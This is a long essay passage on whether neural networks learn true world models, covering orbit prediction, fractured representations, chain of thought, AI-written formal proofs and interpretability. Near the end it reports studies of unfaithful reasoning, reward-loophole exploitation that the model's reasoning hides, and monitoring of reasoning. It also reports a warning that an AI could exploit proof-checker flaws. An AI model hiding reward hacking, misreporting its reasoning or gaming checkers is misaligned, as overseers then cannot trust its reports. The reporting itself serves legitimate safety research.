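The strange formulas are weak evidence that the network contains five laws of its own. The search program, which builds formulas from sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, returns one for any set of numbers, and all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network. The formulas do show that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, and a more direct test supports that conclusion. The researchers set 100 small tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of a system's state, and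 the network often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for different ones.

They found a related pattern in Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. A transformer trained on lists of moves chose a legal next move 99.9% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned similar models to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Training on next moves doesn't require a network to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves. Training on moves first still helped the transformer judge which player has more discs, raising its accuracy from 75% to 96%.

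Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces. Within one system the masses don't change, so the force is a constant divided by the square of the distance between planet and star, and one value is enough to find that constant. Most of the models' predictions were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

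### Kepler or Newton, depending on the context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the transformer's failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range of 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector. These vectors start out random, so those of neighbouring bins are unrelated until training brings them together. After training, a linear probe of the bin vectors explained only 86% of the variation in position. For positions spread evenly over 100 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun.

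That can't be the whole explanation, because the network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have extracted them far more accurately than this probe did. But a network with a poor map in its embedding table has to learn distance separately. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that when they doubled the number of bins, they needed about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

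Feeding in plain coordinates avoids the problem but causes another. Each small error in a predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, and within 50 steps the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the correct next position as the target, fixed this by training the network to correct its own errors. A moderate amount of noise worked best, about 0.1 on orbits whose half-lengths ranged from 0.5 to 2.

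The researchers then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's law needs only two, because over a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt².

For example, a planet might move in a circular orbit of radius 1 around a sun whose pull at that distance is 1, with a time step of 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier, the formula gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which matches the true position to three decimal places.

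When a network was limited to two positions, a linear probe of its hidden states explained 99.9% of the variation in force. With 100 positions, that figure fell to about 90%, but probes could read off the dimensions and direction of the ellipse with 99.8% accuracy, up from about 90%. The longer context led the network to fit the ellipse and continue it. It also predicted better over long stretches, because it could average out noise across 100 positions, which is not possible with two.

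This shows that the form of the solution depends on the network's design as well as the data, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Every orbit in the new study had the same sun, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The suns in the original study differed tenfold in mass, and a sun's mass can't be inferred from two positions. Liu and colleagues also probed for forces instead of repeating the test of fine-tuning on a new task. And they chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law, much as the researchers who taught a small transformer to multiply already knew the running totals.

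### Two networks that draw the same skull

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and the difference can affect what they learn from incomplete data. For example, one network might compute |x| as w × |x| with w = 1, and another as a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x) with a = b = 1. Changing w to 2 makes the function equally steeper on both sides of zero, but changing a to 2 makes it steeper only for positive x. If the training data contained only positive x, the first network would also be correct for negative x, while the second would never learn b.

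In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) call a solution fractured if it splits one regularity into separate pieces, and entangled if things that should vary independently affect one another. For example, changing a person's hair colour in a generated picture might also change the leaves in the background. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce both faults. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which each regularity appears once and separate things stay separate.

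The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the parents of the next generation, which the program made by altering the small networks that drew those parents. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returns the pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's response to every possible input. Each hidden unit also produces one number per pixel, so researchers can display it as a picture too.

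One of the site's pictures was a roughly symmetric skull. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt its network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed, then trained a copy from random weights by gradient descent until it drew a skull that looked the same. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and later units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units showed irregular patchworks, and the two sides didn't match until the output layer.

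They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made an eye wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight only distorted the picture. Viewing the trained network along other axes, such as its main directions of variation, didn't reveal any hidden order.

The evolved network inherited its symmetry from ancestors that became symmetric between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any of them resembled a skull. Later features built on that symmetry. Gradient descent optimized directly for the target and fitted each side separately. The optimizer may not be the main cause of this difference, however. In earlier work, the same evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder picture as its explicit target and no human breeders, produced networks with many more units and connections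 than the originals. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the open-ended search matters more than the algorithm.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained network. Its training set included every pixel, so it had no missing pixels to infer and nothing to gain from learning the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues raise the possibility that a network trained to draw thousands of skulls might find symmetry the more efficient solution, but they leave this for later work. They also judged order and disorder mostly by eye.

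### Training for regular units

Gradient descent can produce more regular units when a second network is added. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) calls this network a unified factored organizer. It squeezes the activity of the first network's units through a layer of only a few numbers and is trained to reconstruct the activity from them. The first network is trained to keep the reconstruction error low while also doing its task, which favours units with simple patterns. The researchers rescale the activity beforehand so that the first network can't lower the error just by shrinking the activity.

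The second network trains only on the parts it already reconstructs best. If it trained on everything, it would adapt to the irregular units instead of pushing them to change.

On a Picbreeder butterfly, this produced hidden units that were more symmetric and followed the butterfly's main shape. It didn't work with every random starting point, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. As with the skull, the results were judged by eye.

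Sheppard and colleagues turned to grokking to get a measurable effect. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97 and counted the steps until it solved 99% of the rest. Each result is the median of eight runs, all with the same weight decay.

| What the second network reconstructs | Steps to 99% | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (weight decay only) | 98,000 | 1 |
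| One hidden unit's activity across many problems | 48,000 | 2.0 |
| One attention link's strength across many problems | 8,000 | 12.3 |
| A whole layer's hidden units on one problem | 31,000 | 3.2 |
| A whole layer's attention links on one problem | 13,000 | 7.5 |

When the second network trained on everything, the largest speed-up was 2.6 times, so the selective training mattered. Without weight decay, the plain transformer took 1.255 million steps to reach 99% and the fastest variant took 11,000, but two of that variant's eight runs didn't reach 99%.

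The twelvefold speedup comes from the best of four variants, with settings the team found by trial and error. It counts only the main network's training steps, not the computation used to train the second network. It also depends on the baseline, since the team chose a weight decay at which the plain transformer took about 100,000 steps. Every run in that comparison eventually solved the problems, so the experiment shows that regular units help a network find a general rule sooner, not that the rule works on a wider range of problems. The team hasn't yet tried the method on a language model.

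Modular arithmetic may be an especially favourable case for learning a unified solution. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, argues that networks learn fragmented solutions by default, because many solutions fit the data, training usually finds a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to replace it once its predictions are good. A unified solution typically requires training that strongly favours simpler solutions and a subject that contains a regularity to find. Division modulo 97 has an exact regularity, and weight decay favours the simpler solution.

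Much of what a language model learns about people has no such regularity. A model can't derive Obama's birthplace from Merkel's, so it has to store the two separately, and a fragmented store is the right form for such facts. The argument for unification applies to what these facts share, such as the procedure for looking up a birthplace, which two-hop questions rely on.

### Evidence from large models

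Most of the evidence that language models have fractured representations comes from their answers. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but when asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 all three times. GPT-4 gets both right. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed to do the same for an ape. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no single general operation for adding a thumb.

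They acknowledge that such errors tend to vanish as models grow, but reply that the fracture may remain behind correct answers, as it does in the skull. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour, because wrong answers support it while right answers don't count against it. Studies that look inside networks provide better support. One found that an Othello network tracks the board with many narrow rules, one of which applies only if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Another found that Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with many small rules, although neither study shows that such rules cause failures on new problems.

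A disorderly representation also needn't affect the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks mathematically and found that networks can have similar representations but different functions, or similar functions but different representations. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2.45 twice computes 6x to within rounding, as does one that multiplies by 60 and then by 0.1. Both generalise equally well and react the same way to noise in the input.

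A random error of about 0.1 in each weight typically changes the first network's multiplier by about 0.35 and the second's by about 6. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that a network must represent its task in a particular way to resist noise in its weights, but not to achieve low error on new data or resist noise in its input.

This weakens the claim that the trained skull network must generalise badly, since the disorder doesn't show in its outputs. It also explains why changing the weights exposed the difference, and why the disorder could matter later, since fine-tuning changes weights. The orbit transformer did almost perfectly on its original task but failed when it had to learn a new one.

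Large models do sometimes form tidy representations of abstract structure, which go with better inference. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and models a game with four invented words, such as "baf" and "zir". For each word, the player chose left or right and won money for a correct choice. Occasionally, all the correct choices reversed without warning. A player who only memorises has to relearn each word, but one who works out that there are two sets of rules can reverse every answer after a single mistake.

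People did this more often than the models, and larger open models did it more often than smaller ones. In sessions where a model succeeded, it answered about 80% of the next trials correctly after its first mistake, compared with over 90% for people. In its hidden states in these sessions, the step from one set of rules to the other was roughly the same vector whichever response and reward were involved, so the conditions formed parallelograms like the one for king and queen. This structure was strongest in the middle and upper layers, while the lower layers mainly encoded which word had appeared.

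Interventions suggest that the geometry contributes to the inference. Training a model on sequences from the game made the steps about 33% more parallel, although the training did not target this. When Zeng and Wang rewarded this geometry in the upper layers, sessions with successful inference became 2.7 times as common. This is further evidence against Venkatasubramanian's low opinion of geometry, at least for a hidden rule with two settings. The game is small and artificial, and rewarding the geometry required researchers to know which two sets of rules the model had to tell apart.

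## What written steps, tools and proof checkers add, and whether the model can explain itself

Venkatasubramanian's remedy for the faults of learned geometry draws on expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1980s. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules, such as "if the pressure is rising and the outlet is closed, open the relief valve". Venkatasubramanian recalls that critics found these programs shallow and brittle, and he sees the same faults in language models. He proposes "large knowledge models", which would combine learned vectors with rules, ontologies (formal maps of a field's concepts and their relations) and the laws of physics and chemistry. He expects these hybrids to be more reliable and easier to interpret, and to need less data. He mainly has science and engineering in mind, because a wrong guess in a chemical plant does more harm than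 a bad film recommendation. He also accepts that nobody can write down an equation for language or vision as one can for a circle.

The strongest systems did come to use symbols, but AI companies trained models to write the symbols rather than encoding experts' knowledge as rules. The models write intermediate steps in words and formulas (a chain of thought), programs that a computer runs, and proofs that a checker accepts or rejects. AlphaGeometry, which Venkatasubramanian cites, is the closest match to the proposal. It pairs a language model with a program that deduces facts about a figure by fixed rules. A general proof checker's fixed rules are rules of logic, so knowledge of geometry or chemistry has to come from the model or from libraries of earlier proofs.

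### Why writing steps adds power

A language model does the same amount of calculation for every token it produces. Qwen2.5-7B passes each one through 28 layers, however hard the question. If the model writes 100 tokens before answering, and each goes back in as input, the last of them can be the result of 2,800 layers of calculation.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a question lists a series of swaps. The ball's position after the 500th swap depends on its position after the 499th. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, but longer lists still need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. If the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, every step is a simple lookup.

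Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much an idealised transformer gains from written steps.

| Written steps for a question of n tokens | What becomes possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only a fairly small class of problems | Can't follow five cups through lists of every length |
| About log n | At most slightly more | Still can't always tell whether one-way links connect two points |
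| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do | Can follow the cups |
| About n² | More again | Can tell whether one-way links connect two points |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time | Can solve systems of linear equations |

The "can't" entries depend on standard but unproved conjectures in complexity theory. The last row matters most for Venkatasubramanian's argument. A transformer that is allowed to write enough steps can do whatever any reasonably fast program can do, including any expert system of that speed. So in principle, a network that writes out its steps could apply the "algebraic" rules he wants to add.

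The proof shows how vectors can carry out exact steps. Each written token records one move of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer has to look up the machine's last visit to the same tape position, which requires checking whether two counts are equal. Attention computes averages, so at token i it produces x/i instead of the count x. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore pair x/i with 1/i and rescale the pair to length 1. The result depends only on x, and two such vectors have a dot product of exactly 1 only if their counts are equal.

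The margin is so small that 16-bit numbers can't distinguish the dot product for counts of 100 and 101, about 0.999999995, from 1. The theorem avoids this problem by letting precision grow with the length of the text and by using an idealised form of attention. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result by Li and colleagues for numbers of limited precision. With written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problem grows.

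Written steps also remove noise. Suppose a network adds hours on the clock face with a random error of about 4 degrees each time. It picks the right hour unless the error exceeds 15 degrees, which happens about once in 5,700 sums. If the network adds 100 numbers and keeps the running total as an angle, the error grows to about 40 degrees and the final hour is right only 29% of the time. If it writes down the hour after every sum, the next sum starts from that hour's row in the embedding table, which is the same every time. All 100 sums are then right 98% of the time.

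Writing a token can remove small errors in the hidden state because a token holds so little information. Choosing one of Qwen's 152,064 tokens conveys about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state has room for over 57,000. But a wrong token is recorded just as precisely as a right one, and later steps build on it. Attention also has access to the hidden states at earlier positions, so a model can use information that it never wrote down.

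### Proofs, physics problems and software

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question that Leslie Valiant posed in the late 1970s. The question concerns the determinant and the permanent, two formulas that students can compute by hand. *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) illustrates them with the 3 × 3 table of the numbers 1 to 9. Both formulas use the same six products, each made by multiplying one number from every row and every column. Three of them (45, 84 and 96) add up to 225, and so do the other three (105, 72 and 48). The determinant subtracts the second total from the first, which gives 0, and the permanent adds the two, which gives 450. Computed this way, both need a number of operations that grows very quickly with the size of the table. The determinant has a fast method, and the new proofs show that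 the permanent has none that uses only addition and multiplication.

According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least exp(c (log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c. This equals n raised to the power c (log n)^(1/3), which grows with n, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. OpenAI's bound has the same form, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best earlier bound for the permanent was about n² log n, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

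Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a small program, the kernel, can verify step by step. Anthropic's version has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has 440,000. Three days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that its more than 175,000 modules passed two independent checkers.

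Models can also formalise existing proofs. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills 129 pages, and mathematicians had been working for years towards a version that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, finished one in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

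In physics there is usually no proof checker, only a final answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One problem is to find the spacing of the dominant disturbances in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which requires simulating the flow and measuring the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run scripts, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of about $2.30. Without the web it got 46. The researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

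The problem that Astra and every other model missed was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, which is the step from Georgette's picture to Alice's equation. One problem is weak evidence, though, especially since its solution depends on a loose reading of the question.

Weaker models made mistakes that resemble shortcut learning. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 used formulas from a paper on the five-dimensional case without adapting them. Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, once used starting data from a relevant paper instead of the data specified in the question. GLM made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest.

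The results in software bear most directly on extrapolation. Programmers commonly look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs until something crashes, but this checks only the inputs tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes. There are about 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test individually.

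A Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes the method in more detail. Claude converted each existing fuzz test into a formal statement that no input causes a failure, then wrote a proof for Rocq, a checker similar to Lean. The proofs total about 180 million lines. Where a program had a bug, the statement was false and could not be proved, so trying to prove it exposed the bug. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

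### Where the exactness comes from

These results could mean that systems built on vectors reason exactly, so learned geometry is no barrier, or that the exactness comes from discrete text and the checker, while the vectors supply only guesses. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, leans towards the second view. He considers writing proofs an ideal job for language models. It doesn't matter if they make things up, he argues, because "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof".

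The record so far supports the value of checking. Aaronson (2026) notes in the post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed to be retracted, while several without one have.

With a proof checker, a model can make up for low reliability by trying more times. Suppose a model proved each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems behind Fermat's Last Theorem with 99.99% reliability and nobody checked the proofs. The chance that all of them were right would be about 5%. If a checker tests each proof separately, a model that succeeds only half the time needs about 59,000 attempts to prove every theorem correctly.

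But a checker can't find a proof. A text of 1,000 tokens from Qwen's vocabulary is one of about 10^5,182 possible texts, nearly all of them nonsense. In these systems the network, working with its vectors, directs the search towards the few that work. The physics results support this, because they were produced without a checker. Scripts did the numerical work, but the model chose the equations and wrote the scripts, and it was right 49 times out of 50.

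Both conclusions are partly right. A network can work without the exact readouts that Quigley failed to find in GloVe and word2vec. At each step it has to give a suitable token the highest score, by a margin larger than the noise, and do so often enough for a checker, a script or a second look to catch the remaining errors. Venkatasubramanian was right that geometry works better with symbols, but wrong to expect that people would have to supply the symbolic knowledge, at least in mathematics and programming.

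A proof checker's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what was intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers, so a theorem that contains a − b may not mean what a casual reader assumes. Aaronson adds that bugs in Lean's kernel have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws to prove something false. He sees no sign that this has happened, but he wants developers to fix the flaws urgently.

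Outside mathematics, a proved statement also has to match the world. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) stresses that the software guarantees hold for specified starting points in a modelled computer and operating system. Similarly, a proof that a controller keeps a tank's pressure safe depends on how well the equations describe the tank. Somebody has to write and defend those equations, so Venkatasubramanian's call for first-principles knowledge still applies. A proof checker can't help with a fact such as Merkel's place of birth, because the fact doesn't follow from any axioms.

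The physics problems test only a late stage of research. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist first has to construct a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and the new problems they propose tend to depend on uninteresting details. The researchers present these as impressions, not measurements.

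### Whether the model can explain its answer

Venkatasubramanian thinks that language models, like Georgette, don't explain themselves because, for them, there is nothing to explain.

An explanation can justify an answer or describe how someone reached it. His view no longer holds as a claim about justification, because a Lean proof justifies its conclusion to anyone with a computer, even without access to the vectors of the model that wrote it. A proof can do this without helping people understand why the conclusion is true. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

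Describing how it reached an answer is harder for a model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path estimated the total at roughly 92, while a parallel path used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

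The model's account is a good justification of 95 but a false report of its own calculation. The researchers suggested that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing sums in a single pass. So, contrary to Venkatasubramanian, there was a calculation to explain, and the researchers could partly recover it when the model could not. People show a similar mismatch. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet never mentioned position when asked for their reasons.

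If Claude had instead written out the column addition before answering, those steps might have been the real calculation, and describing them would have been an accurate report. This depends on how much the answer relies on the written steps.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with one, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so honest reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both mentioned it less often on harder questions.

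In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where a loophole earned the reward without solving the task. The model learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings it mentioned the loophole less than 2% of the time.

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything, so these tests may show written reasoning at its least informative. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by making the hints so complicated that the model had to work through them to benefit, and its use of the hint then appeared in the text. This fits the theory of expressive power, since a model has to write out at least some of its working when a problem needs more steps in a row than its layers can supply. On other problems, the text may be a made-up account of how the model reached an answer it already had.

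Late in 2025, OpenAI's researchers reported that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that monitors detected misbehaviour much better with access to the reasoning than when they had only actions and final answers. Companies have since replaced the models in these studies. Written reasoning is useful evidence of what drove an answer, particularly for long calculations, but if the text omits a reason, that is only weak evidence that the reason played no part.

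### What researchers can recover from the vectors

If a model's explanations of its own workings are unreliable, researchers can try to infer how it works from its hidden states. This has worked best in small networks trained on a single task, such as the one Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. For ordinary sums in large models, neither the helix nor the many small rules fully explains the behaviour.

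Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to study larger models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, in the hope that each nonzero number stands for a recognisable concept. Anthropic used this kind of method to find the 10 million patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet that Venkatasubramanian cites as evidence of geometric knowledge.

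*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three common faults in what such methods find. Changing one feature often alters several behaviours, the same change can have different effects on similar inputs, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them. The results also depend on the text that researchers use to train the autoencoder. In one case, a request-refusal feature that appeared in chat-style text didn't carry over when the same model processed ordinary web pages.

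Lee and colleagues use a translation model to illustrate a deeper problem. Suppose that in some set of texts every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron fires whenever the model uses the masculine form of "doctor" in Spanish. It might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men, which would be harmless. No experiment on those texts can show which it detects. Researchers need sentences in which only one of the properties is present, such as one about a female doctor. The same problem arose for the image classifier when outline and texture always agreed, so incomplete data can mislead the people interpreting a model as well as the model itself.

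Another approach is the concept bottleneck model, which is built to predict concepts that experts have named and base its answer on them. In a 2020 study of knee X-rays that Lee and colleagues cite, the model's predictions about osteoarthritis improved considerably when specialists corrected the concepts it had got wrong. Of all these methods, this comes closest to the combination of learned geometry and expert knowledge that Venkatasubramanian asked for, and a doctor can see which concept led to a diagnosis. However, experts have to choose and label the concepts for each task, and a list made for one task rarely suits another.
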